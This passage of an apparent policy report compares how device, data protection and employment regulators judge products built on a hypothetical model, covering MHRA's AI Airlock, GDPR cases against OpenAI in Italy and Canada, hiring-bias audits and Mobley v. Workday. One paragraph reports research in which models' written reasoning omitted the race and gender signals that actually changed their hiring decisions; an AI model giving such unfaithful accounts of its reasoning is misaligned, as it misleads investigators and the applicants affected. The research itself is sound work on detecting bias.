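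In June 2025 the Coordination Group and the European Artificial Intelligence Board issued joint guidance, MDCG 2025-6, on how device law and the AI Act apply together. Under the guidance, an AI device is high-risk through the device route only if a notified body must assess it. The AI Act does not change its device class. Makers may keep a single set of technical documentation and add the AI Act's requirements to their existing quality system. The guidance predates the 2026 amendments, so its timetable is out of date.

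The public learns less about these assessments than about American ones. Notified bodies don't publish their reviews, and the Regulation requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices. A product like UpDoc in a lower class could reach European patients without a public document comparable to the FDA's decision summary.

### The UK's Airlock and national commission

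Great Britain still applies rules derived from older EU directives, which let manufacturers place much software in the lowest class and declare its compliance themselves. The class can depend on whether a device allows "direct diagnosis", and the MHRA found continuing uncertainty about what that means for software that writes ordinary sentences.

The second phase of the Airlock ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven products. The most useful results for a supervisor of M's products came from TORTUS, which listens to consultations and drafts clinical notes. Possible output beyond the product's intended purpose, such as content that amounted to clinical decision support, appeared in about 39% of real notes without active safeguards and 20% with them.

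A safeguard against users manipulating the system greatly reduced this drift in a virtual test but had no significant effect in real use, because the clinicians weren't trying to manipulate it. Another safeguard, which removes invented content, worked in both settings. A regulator that had seen only the virtual results would have overrated the first safeguard. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*, the companies ran the tests and analysed the results themselves, so the figures need some caution.

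The programme also raised doubts about whether human review would remain an effective safeguard. TORTUS reached a precision of 0.989 in real use, and workshop participants expected clinicians to check such a reliable product less carefully over time. The MHRA suggests watching for indirect signs of this, such as how long staff spend on a review and how much they edit.

A separate body, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, reported on 10 September 2026. It recommended staged authorisation, in which a new product would begin under close supervision and earn fuller authorisation through its performance. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to the L-plates of learner drivers. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission also thought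 some self-declared software may need more oversight before use, and proposed fines for makers who break the rules. In the commission's call for evidence, 73% of respondents doubted that the current framework is sufficient for safety and performance, but respondents chose to take part, so the figure doesn't measure opinion in general. The government has not yet published its response.

### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after it

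The FDA asked whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device before sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. Monitoring could mean repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of real cases and watching for declining performance.

Since 2024, Innolitics has argued for requiring less evidence before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterward. It says a study before sale measures one version on one population, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring, it says, lasts as long as the product is in use and reveals failures nobody predicted. Innolitics has a financial interest in this position because its clients want clearance, but the Airlock's results support its claims about monitoring.

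Lenz doubts the FDA would follow through. The agency has said before that data collected after sale could fill some gaps, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to accept this in practice. Lenz also thinks the monitoring proposals may require new legal powers. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, thinks the FDA may end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates".

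Suppose nurses alone miss one emergency in 100, nurses using the triage tool miss one in 50, and the hospitals with the tool see 100 emergencies a day. After a month, they will have missed about 60 emergencies instead of 30, and good monitoring would detect the increase. Shadow deployment over the same month would have revealed the tool's errors while the nurses made every decision, without the 30 extra misses. But if the tool would have halved the nurses' misses, a month of shadow deployment would mean about 15 misses that the tool could have prevented, and nobody knows beforehand which case applies.

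The calculation also assumes that someone records every miss. A patient the tool rated as not urgent may go home and then to a different hospital, and the first hospital may never find out. Insulin dosing is easier to monitor because the next blood sugar reading arrives within a day or so. The trade is therefore more defensible for a device like UpDoc than for the triage tool, even though a wrong answer from either could kill. For triage, the British commission's staged approach is the better compromise, provided that the first hospitals follow up the patients the tool rated as not urgent.

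## How a data protection authority judges the model and its products

A data protection authority can examine how the developer trained Model M, how the bank uses M on loan applicants and how an employer uses it to rank CVs, because data protection law covers personal data in every sector. The authority may start by asking whose medical histories were in the training text, a question that a device regulator need not ask before clearing the triage tool.

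The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. M's developer is the controller for the training run, and the bank is the controller for its applicants' data. A company that runs M for the bank is usually a processor, which handles the data on the bank's instructions. The HR firm is probably a processor for the employers who buy its tool, but it becomes a controller if it uses their applicants' CVs to improve the tool for its own purposes.

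A controller needs a legal basis for each use of personal data and must be able to prove that it complied, a duty the GDPR calls accountability. An authority can therefore fine a company even if its product works perfectly. It can also order the company to stop using the data or delete it.

### When a model counts as anonymous

The national authorities are members of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). In September 2024 the Irish authority asked the Board for common answers about AI models, because the authorities had no agreed position. The Board replied in December with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Authorities should take "utmost account" of it, but they still decide each case on its facts.

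The Irish authority first asked whether a trained model still contains personal data. If it doesn't, the GDPR does not apply to running the model, though it still covers the training and whatever users type in. M contains no list of names, only numbers that encode statistical relationships between pieces of text. OpenAI made a similar argument to the Italian authority, according to the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). OpenAI said personal data should count as dematerialised once the company has split the text into tokens, the numbered fragments on which a model trains.

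The EDPB did not accept as a general rule that models trained on personal data are anonymous, because researchers have extracted training data from some models. Under its test, a model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood, for every person in the training data, that somebody could extract their personal data directly from the model or obtain it through a query, intentionally or not. The authority has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account their cost and the available technology.

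That standard is hard to meet for a widely used model. If the developer sends M 100,000 prompts and none produces a real person's details, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 in 100,000. But if M answers 500 million similar prompts a day, a rate just under that limit would still mean almost 15,000 leaks a day.

A filter on M's answers can stop the chatbot from revealing someone's home address, but it doesn't protect against a person who has the weights. The EDPB therefore accepts that an authority may reach different conclusions about a public model and one that only a company's employees can use. It also lists evidence the authority can examine: which sources the developer excluded, how it removed personal details, and whether it used differential privacy, a training technique that limits how much any one person's data can affect the model. Test results also count,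 but only for the attacks tested. If the authority cannot confirm from the documents that the developer took effective measures, it may conclude that the developer has breached its accountability duty.

### Whether the developer had a legal basis for training

A developer that collects text from a large part of the web can't ask everyone mentioned in it for consent, so it will usually rely on "legitimate interest". This legal basis allows an organisation to use personal data for its own purposes if it passes a three-step test.

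The first step is to identify an interest that is lawful, precisely stated and real. The EDPB gives developing a conversational assistant as an example, so M's developer should pass this step easily. The second step is to show that using the personal data was necessary. If M would perform as well with invented names and email addresses, the developer did not need the real ones.

In the third step, the authority weighs the interest against the rights of the people concerned, and most disputes will probably arise here. Much depends on what those people could reasonably expect. Someone who complained about a landlord on a public forum in 2009 could hardly have expected a company to train a chatbot on the complaint, and a sentence in the developer's privacy policy is not enough to show otherwise. The developer can improve its position with safeguards beyond what the law already requires, such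 as waiting between collecting the data and training on them so that people have time to object, or skipping websites that prohibit scraping.

People keep a right to object, but it is hard to remove one person's data from a trained model. OpenAI told the Garante that it handles erasure requests by blocking the information in ChatGPT's answers and excluding it from future training, which leaves the existing model unchanged.

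The GDPR's rules on sensitive data could pose a larger problem. They prohibit the use of data about health, political opinions and other sensitive matters unless a specific exception applies. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that when an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time, the prohibition covers the whole set if even one sensitive item has no exception. M's training text almost certainly includes somebody's diagnosis. Under a strict reading, the developer's collection could be unlawful even if it passed all three steps. The EDPB mentioned the ruling but did not analyse what it means for AI models.

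### What unlawful training means for later use

According to the EDPB, an authority that decides M's developer trained the model unlawfully may impose a fine, temporarily limit the processing or order the developer to erase part of the data set. If partial erasure isn't possible, the authority may order the deletion of the whole data set or even of the model, provided this is proportionate. It can also consider whether retraining would solve the problem.

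The effect on M's products depends on whether personal data remain in M and on who uses it.

| Situation | Products concerned | Effect of the unlawful training |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data remain in M, and the developer uses it | General chatbot, developer's hiring product | May make the developer's later use unlawful; the authority decides case by case |
| Personal data remain in M, and another controller uses it | Loan assistant, triage tool, CV-screening tool | The authority examines whether that controller checked M's origins properly |
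| The developer made M anonymous before anyone used it | All five | Should not affect later use, though the authority may still act against the developer over the training |

In the last case, the GDPR would still apply to the applicant and patient data that the products handle. But the developer has a strong reason to claim that M is anonymous, since a successful claim protects all its customers.

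The EDPB's second situation largely answers Wang and colleagues' question about a firm that adapts somebody else's unlawfully trained model. The firm is not automatically in breach, but it can't ignore the unlawful training.

### The checks that the bank and the HR firm must make

The EDPB expects a controller that uses someone else's model to assess whether the developer trained it lawfully. The EDPB says this assessment should consider the source of the data, including whether they came from a data breach, and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. After such a finding, the controller can no longer say that it did not know about the infringement.

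The depth of the bank's assessment depends on the risk to the people in M's training data, who are mostly not its customers. The loan assistant asks about income and debts and does not need to discuss other people. The bank could therefore justify a fairly short review, even though the AI Act treats credit assessment as high-risk. It might read the developer's public summary of its training content, search for decisions against the developer, ask about any gaps, and add a contract term requiring notice of future findings.

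The CV-screening tool needs a closer look because an applicant may also appear in M's training data. Suppose a local news site reported that an applicant with an unusual name had sued an employer. M might connect the name with the story and rank the CV lower. The HR firm can test for this by running the same CV with and without the name. If the HR firm is only a processor, the duty to assess M's origins falls on the employers, who know even less about M than the firm does.

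If the controller relies on legitimate interest, it must also weigh the developer's unlawful conduct in its own balancing exercise. It can count technical protections in its favour, such as filters it cannot remove that keep M from disclosing personal data.

Once the AI Act's high-risk duties begin, the maker of a high-risk product will have to declare in writing that the product complies with EU data protection law. The EDPB says authorities may take this declaration into account but need not treat it as conclusive. For the CV-screening tool, the HR firm would write the declaration, so an employer would be relying on a firm that never saw M's training data.

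It is also unclear how far these checks apply to a company that only buys access to a model. The EDPB writes about a controller that "acquired" the model and processes the personal data in it, but the bank sends requests to a cloud host and may never hold M's weights. The EDPB also mentions filters that the later controller can't circumvent, which suggests it had hosted models in mind too. A careful bank would make the checks despite this uncertainty.

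The authority can separately examine how the bank treats its applicants, which the checks do not cover. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. If loan officers follow 98% of the assistant's recommendations, the data protection authority may ask, as the bank examiner does, whether a person really makes the decision.

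### Italy's emergency order of 2023

The ChatGPT cases began before any of this guidance existed. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of payment cards.

On 30 March the president of the Italian authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante was concerned that OpenAI had not properly informed the people whose data it used, appeared to have no legal basis for training on that data and did not check users' ages, and that ChatGPT produced false information about people. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy.

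Twelve days later the authority offered to suspend the order on conditions, which the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists. There were nine measures. OpenAI had to:

- explain the training to everyone whose data it had used, including people who had never used ChatGPT;
- let people object, and correct or delete false information about them;
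- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and choose consent or legitimate interest instead;
- introduce age checks;
- run an information campaign in the Italian media, with content agreed with the Garante.

On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had carried out the seven measures due that month, although it was still researching how to correct false information. The Garante had obtained substantial changes within a month from a company with no establishment in the EU, but it had not yet decided whether OpenAI had broken the law.

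### The European taskforce

Several authorities were investigating ChatGPT by then, and the EDPB set up a taskforce so that they could cooperate. The taskforce's conclusions appeared in the EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024). According to *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, a summary by the law firm William Fry, these were only "preliminary views", and the national investigations continued.

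The taskforce examined how to interpret the law and did not issue a joint verdict on OpenAI. Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024) quoted the taskforce as finding that OpenAI's warnings to users helped to avoid misunderstanding but were "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle". The taskforce also took the view that sensitive information being readable online does not by itself mean that people have deliberately made it public. That makes it harder for M's developer to use the exception for sensitive information that people have deliberately made public.

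### The Italian fine of 2024

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision dated 2 November 2024 and ordered a six-month media campaign. It had sent two sets of questions, studied OpenAI's policies and risk assessments, and held a hearing. It found that OpenAI had:

- failed to notify it of the March 2023 breach;
- not shown that it had identified a legal basis for training before it began;
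- informed people inadequately;
- launched without a system to verify age;
- not run the 2023 information campaign as ordered.

The Garante found that OpenAI could not prove it had settled on a legal basis in time. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but the first draft of its data protection impact assessment dated from 24 February 2023. The finding does not rule out legitimate interest as a legal basis for developers in general. The Garante had itself offered OpenAI that basis in 2023 for training on users' data.

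OpenAI argued that the GDPR did not apply when it collected web data, since the service was not yet available in the EU. It also said that the period at issue was short and that it had received no complaints in that time.

### The one-stop-shop and the annulment

The GDPR's one-stop-shop is meant to keep a developer whose chatbot has users in every Member State from facing a separate case in each. If a company has its main or only EU establishment in one country, that country's authority leads on the company's cross-border processing. The other authorities concerned can comment on its draft decision and object to it, and the EDPB settles disputes they can't resolve.

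A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so each national authority can act on its own territory, as the Garante did in 2023. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in March of that year, but the Irish authority recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment only on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante brought its formal charges.

The Garante sent Ireland the files on violations it considered ongoing and kept those on violations it considered complete. OpenAI challenged the Garante's decision in court. In March 2025 a judge suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court of first instance, annulled the decision.

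The court relied mainly on a 2019 EDPB opinion. According to that opinion, if a company creates its main establishment while a case is pending, the case moves to the new lead authority, unless the first authority has already adopted its final decision. The Garante argued that this applied only to continuing violations. The court replied that an authority's competence can't depend on how it classifies a violation, because the classification is part of the case. The Garante's distinction had also split one case between two authorities, while other authorities had sent all their files to Ireland.

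The court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a commentary written the day after the ruling, called the fine the only final GDPR enforcement action on generative AI in Europe. Its author had questioned the size of the fine but thought the findings were hard to contest on the merits. Three years after the first order, there is still no final European decision on whether OpenAI trained its early models lawfully.

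A company under investigation could use the court's rule by opening an Irish office before the decision arrives. The Garante had worked on its case for about twenty months. Opening an office doesn't end the case, because the lead authority inherits the files and the first authority keeps a say, but it can delay it by years. The GDPR allows exceptions for purely local cases, urgent provisional measures and cases the lead authority declines, but the court thought none applied here. An authority could still issue something like the 2023 emergency order, though urgent measures last at most three months.

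The one-stop-shop also assigns a lead authority according to the company rather than the model. If M's developer has its main establishment in Ireland, the Irish authority leads on the training, the chatbot and the hiring product. A bank based in Spain would have the Spanish authority as its lead, and an employer that recruits only in Italy would answer to the Italian authority, the Garante. So up to three authorities could examine M at the same time. The UK is outside the mechanism. The one-stop-shop also does not coordinate data protection authorities with other kinds of regulator, several of which took up the case of xAI's chatbot Grok in 2026.

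### Canada: one investigation, four outcomes

Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta started a joint investigation of ChatGPT in May 2023 and reported on 6 May 2026. They seem to have looked further into the product than the Garante did. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), investigators interviewed OpenAI employees, some of them in San Francisco, and tested ChatGPT in a laboratory as ordinary users between November 2023 and May 2024.

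The investigation covered only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, not the products that other companies had built on them. A Canadian bank with a loan assistant therefore learned something about the model's training but nothing about the bank's own use of it.

Canada has no one-stop-shop for foreign companies. OpenAI argued that the authorities had no power over anything it did before launching ChatGPT, because it had no staff or establishment in Canada. The authorities rejected this argument because the training had used Canadians' data and was inseparable from the service OpenAI later sold there.

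The authorities agreed that OpenAI had collected too much personal information, had not obtained valid consent and had not done enough about inaccurate answers. People also had no easy way to see, correct or delete their data. The outcomes still differed, as the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* sets out:

| Authority | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Federal commissioner | Complaint justified, conditionally resolved | OpenAI's new and promised measures will significantly reduce the remaining risk |
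| British Columbia | Complaint justified, unresolved | Models trained on scraped data breach the province's consent rules |
| Alberta | Complaint justified, unresolved | The same, under Alberta's own consent rules |
| Quebec | Conditionally resolved on purposes, individual rights and accountability; unresolved on consent | Quebec's law; the authority made no findings on openness and accuracy |

All four authorities had the same evidence, so their conclusions differ because their laws differ. The federal commissioner accepted OpenAI's improvements, which include a tool that masks names and phone numbers in training data. In British Columbia and Alberta, these improvements did not make up for the lack of consent. The unresolved findings did not take a product off the market, because OpenAI had already retired the models in question.

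A comparison with Italy is rougher because the authorities asked different questions. Both investigations concluded that OpenAI had trained its models without first securing a proper legal ground and had told people too little. The Garante also dealt with age checks and the March 2023 breach, which were not among the Canadians' seven questions. The Canadians found against OpenAI on accuracy, whereas the Garante charged it with inaccuracy but did not include this among the violations it fined. Even on identical facts, M's developer could satisfy the Irish authority and still be in breach in Alberta, because the GDPR allows training on the basis of legitimate interest and Canadian law relies mainly on consent.

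### Whether a defect in training should count against every product

Italy's data protection code prohibits the use of data that was processed in breach of data protection rules. If authorities applied this rule to M, an unlawful training run would make every product built on M unlawful as long as personal data remained in the model.

There is a good argument for such a rule. Without it, a developer could train on data it had no right to use and sell access to companies that plead ignorance. Everyone in the chain would profit except the people in the training data, who would have lost control of their information. Buyers can also influence developers. A bank that risks a fine for using M will ask about the training data before it signs, and a developer that can't answer will lose sales.

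The buyers would reply that the rule makes them responsible for training data they can't inspect. The HR firm can get a description of M's training data, but not the data themselves, and it probably has no right to an audit. A strict rule could also ban the triage tool even if it never reveals anything about the people in M's training data. That ban would do little for those people and could harm patients. Buyers also couldn't easily avoid the problem by switching models, since other large models also train on scraped text and may have the same defect.

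The EDPB's approach partly answers this objection by taking into account what the buyer did to find out about the defect. It is fair to count the defect against a bank that adopts M after an authority has published a finding, or that keeps using M without reassessing it, but not against a small HR firm that asked sensible questions and received plausible answers.

However, this approach depends on findings that buyers can look up, and Europe has hardly any. A bank that searched in 2025 would have found the Garante's decision against OpenAI. By the end of March 2026 that decision no longer stood, although no court had ruled that the training was lawful. Until authorities produce decisions that survive in court, a buyer's assessment will consist mostly of reading what the developer chooses to publish.

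If an authority orders the developer to delete M, the loan assistant, the triage tool and the CV-screening tool all stop working, even if their makers carried out proper checks. The authority could reduce the damage by allowing time for retraining. The EDPB tells authorities to consider whether a measure is proportionate. The factors it mentions are the risk to the people whose data the developer used, the gravity of the infringement, the volume of data, and the measure's technical and financial feasibility. The list is not exhaustive, so an authority may also consider the hospital's patients, but the EDPB does not mention them.

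## How an employment regulator judges a hiring tool built on the model

The CV-screening tool could comply with data protection law and still reject women more often than men for no good reason. Employment regulators apply discrimination law to decide whether that is unlawful.

### Who supervises hiring tools

In the EU, equality bodies, labour inspectorates and data protection authorities share oversight of hiring tools with whichever authority enforces the AI Act. Equality bodies advise people who complain of discrimination, and in some countries they investigate or go to court. In the UK, applicants bring most claims themselves, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission takes on a small number of cases. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) works alongside state civil rights agencies, and some newer AI laws assign enforcement to a consumer agency or a state attorney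 general.

Discrimination law has no equivalent of the device regulator's review before sale. It governs how employers treat people. Jobs and applicants differ between employers, so the same tool may be lawful for one and unlawful for another, and no single approval could settle its legality in advance.

These bodies mostly employ lawyers and investigators, and governments have seldom paid for engineers. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a 2026 law on automated decisions in hiring, lending, housing and other fields, appropriates $46,190 for its first year on the assumption that the state needs 0.4 of an extra full-time post. Two EU directives, which Member States had to write into national law by June 2026, require governments to give equality bodies the people, technology and money they need, but don't specify an amount.

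### The impact ratio and a change of prompt

American regulators and auditors often start with the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under federal guidelines from 1978, a ratio below four-fifths generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The EEOC has called this threshold "merely a rule of thumb", and it is not the legal test of discrimination.

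An employer runs the CV-screening tool on 300 men and 300 women. The tool selects 90 men (30%) and 66 women (22%). The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.73, so the tool fails the four-fifths rule. The HR firm then deletes the line in its prompt that tells Model M to prefer unbroken work histories, and runs the same applicants through the same version of M. The tool now selects 90 men and 81 women (27%), which raises the ratio to 0.90, and the tool passes.

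Each ratio describes Model M with a particular prompt, group of applicants and cut-off. The regulator would therefore have been wrong to conclude from the first run that M discriminates against women, and the second run doesn't show that M is fair. The regulator can safely record that the tool, in a stated configuration, selected women at 73% of the men's rate for certain jobs.

To help find the cause, the HR firm could run the test again with the original prompt and another developer's model in place of M. If the ratio stays near 0.73, the instruction would probably do harm with any model. If it rises to 0.90, the instruction affects M differently from the other model, and M's developer ought to know.

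The second prompt also matters legally. Under the American doctrine of disparate impact, a hiring method can be unlawful because of its effect, even if nobody intended to discriminate. An employer can defend the method as job-related and necessary, but can still lose if it refuses an equally useful alternative that does less harm. The second prompt is such an alternative if the people it selects do the job equally well. European law on indirect discrimination reaches a similar result by asking whether a practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

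The ratio is unreliable for small groups. If 30 men and 30 women apply and the tool selects nine men and seven women, the ratio is 0.78, and selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.89. With 300 in each group, a gap as large as the first would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. A gap of two percentage points gives a ratio of 0.96 if the tool selects 50% of one group and 48% of the other, but 0.67 if it selects 6% and 4%.

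### What controlled studies have found

Researchers usually test hiring models by changing an applicant's apparent identity and as little else as possible. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of fourteen models 24,024 pairs of profiles for real American entry-level jobs. The profiles in a pair differed only in name, one typical of White Americans and the other of Black Americans. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone screen.

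The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, more than the 1.6 points that a field experiment had found among large American employers. The thirteen later models showed either no clear gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black names. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, in one case by 5.80 points. The study used the same short prompt throughout, so it can't show how much a hiring firm's own instructions would change these figures.

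Karvonen and Marks (2025) varied the setting in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. In simple tests with an instruction not to discriminate, the models showed little bias. The researchers then added details a real employer would include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, three leading commercial models developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points in interview rates. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all settings, gaps reached 12 points and favoured Black and female candidates.

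The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for résumés where changing only the demographic signal had reversed the decision. An investigator who reads the tool's explanations could therefore miss the bias. Karvonen and Marks usually brought the gaps below one point by neutralising the directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to race and gender. This requires access to the model's internals, which the HR firm lacks because it only sends requests to M, so it would have to ask M's developer.

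Pay estimates point the other way. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, keeping the work history, education and skills the same but varying the signals of gender and ethnicity. They had five models estimate salaries, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. The male versions got higher average estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Changing the role widened the gap for some models and narrowed it for others. Part of the gap came from wording, because the female versions used adjectives such as "empathetic" and the male ones "decisive". Where the effect of the name, title and pronouns was statistically detectable, it accounted for a third to three-fifths of the gap.

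The design of the test can also produce a bad impact ratio. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, asked nine open-weight models to compare résumés in pairs. When they forbade ties, they got an impact ratio of 0.39, which looks like severe discrimination. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models called at least 94% of the pairs equal, and the apparent discrimination disappeared. The models had mostly been choosing whichever résumé came first. Chen and Xiao also found that models could often infer an applicant's ethnic background from descriptions of hobbies and community work, so an employer can't assume that removing names prevents discrimination.

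A regulator therefore has no good basis for presuming which group a tool built on M will disadvantage. It should test the tool with the employer's real prompt, job description and cut-off, and check that the result still holds when the CVs are reordered.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires an employer that uses an automated hiring tool to have an independent auditor calculate the tool's impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity every year. The employer must also publish a summary and notify candidates. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

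The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law using a narrow definition of the tools it covers. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool is covered only if the employer relies on it exclusively, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer can decide for itself that its recruiters' use of the ranking doesn't meet this definition, and so publish nothing.

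Gerchick and colleagues searched for published audits until November 2024 and found 116, which covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Because of the definition, the low number doesn't prove that the other companies broke the law. The audits they found had serious gaps. Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and the researchers showed that including them could often bring a tool's ratio below four-fifths. In the example with the better prompt, the ratio is 0.90. If another 200 applicants, all women, left the gender question blank and the tool selected 30 of them, the women's rate would be 111 out of 500, or 22.2%, and the ratio would be 0.74.

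Tools that score candidates raise another problem, since the law has auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. An auditor might find 156 of 300 men and 144 of 300 women above it, a comfortable ratio of 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 60, who are 40 men and 20 women, the ratio of interview rates is 0.5.

The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", DLA Piper reports. City staff had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had also not consulted the city's technology office, which could have provided some of the expertise it lacked. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's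 recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

### Federal policy and the state rules

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate impact. In January 2025 the EEOC removed its guidance on AI and discrimination from its website. In April, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact cases the lowest possible priority, and in September the EEOC told its staff to close pending charges that relied on disparate impact alone. Congress has not changed the statute, so applicants can still sue, but they have to gather the evidence themselves. This loss of enforcement matters a great deal for a tool built on M, because few rejected applicants can calculate a selection rate.

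States have moved in the other direction.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Main effect on hiring tools | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| California civil rights regulations | In force since 1 October 2025 | Apply employment discrimination law to automated systems; employers keep records for four years | Civil Rights Department; private lawsuits |
| Illinois Human Rights Act amendments | In force since 1 January 2026 | Require notice of AI use and ban discriminatory use | Department of Human Rights; private lawsuits |
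| California privacy regulations | Apply from 1 January 2027 | Require notice and access to information, and an opt-out or human appeal | Privacy agency; attorney general |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Applies from 1 January 2027 | Requires notice, an explanation after rejection, and human review where commercially reasonable | Attorney general |

The Illinois amendments, which Cunningham and Witt (2026) summarise, cover an employer's use of AI regardless of the underlying model. Under California's civil rights regulations, evidence that an employer tested for bias, or failed to, can count in a lawsuit. The HR firm's comparison of two prompts would therefore help an employer if it switched to the better prompt, but hurt it if it ignored the results.

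The California and Colorado rules that start in January differ mainly in how much a tool must influence the decision to be covered. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that California's privacy rules apply only if the tool substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not cover a CV-screening tool if a recruiter understands the ranking, looks at the other evidence and can change the outcome. Even a covered employer need not offer an opt-out or appeal for a tool that solely assesses ability to do the job, if the tool works and does not unlawfully discriminate. Colorado's law covers any ranking that is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

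Colorado also requires the supplier to tell employers about updates, including changes to model parameters, that are likely to materially affect the tool's results. The HR firm would have to give notice if it moved the tool to a version of M that ranked people differently. Early enforcement will probably be light. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, quotes the state as planning to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber wanted a grace period of at least twelve months after the rules became final. They were still an interim draft in late October.

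### The UK's audits of recruitment software

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, audited companies that make AI tools for finding, screening and selecting candidates. It did this with the companies' agreement and without waiting for complaints, and published the results in November 2024. Some tools let recruiters filter out people with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed applicants' gender or ethnicity from their names, usually without their knowledge, and these guesses were too inaccurate for monitoring bias. Some suppliers had wrongly classed themselves as data processors, although they used applicants' data for their own purposes. The regulator made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them at least in part.

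New York's auditors calculate ratios from whatever data an employer has, whereas the British auditors could examine how a product worked and have the maker change it. Since one supplier serves many employers, correcting one filter can help applicants to all of them. But the British audits were based on data protection law, made no finding of discrimination under the Equality Act and left out generative AI. They provide little evidence of how a tool built on M would behave.

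### Mobley v. Workday and the supplier's liability

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the HR software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that used its platform. Workday argued that it was not his prospective employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue because federal discrimination law counts an employer's agents as employers. According to the complaint, employers had Workday reject some applicants and move others forward, a task they traditionally do themselves. The judge distinguished this from supplying a spreadsheet or an email program, which an employer might use to sort applicants by its own criteria.

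In May 2025 the judge let the age claims go forward provisionally on behalf of other applicants over 40. On 22 June 2026 she ruled that California's discrimination law can apply to out-of-state applicants, because Workday allegedly directed the conduct from its California headquarters. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that the judge also allowed a claim that the software treats gaps in employment history as a sign of disability to proceed. She dismissed a claim concerning Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday denies that its tools consider protected traits, and the June ruling did not decide whether they discriminate.

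The HR firm is in much the same position as Workday. Its tool ranks applicants for employers, and its first prompt lowers the ranking of applicants with gaps in their work history. M's developer is also in that position for its own hiring product.

It is much less certain that this reasoning applies to the developer when the HR firm makes the tool. A claimant could argue that M does the ranking and, unlike a spreadsheet, weighs a person's career. The developer would answer that no employer delegated anything to it, that it may not know the employers exist, and that the HR firm wrote the criteria. The developer has the better argument under the federal reasoning so far, because agency depends on delegation. Its position would be weaker if it had fine-tuned M to rank CVs for the HR firm or advertised M for that purpose. California's civil rights regulations are slightly more favorable to the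 claimant, because their definition of an agent includes someone who acts for an employer indirectly.

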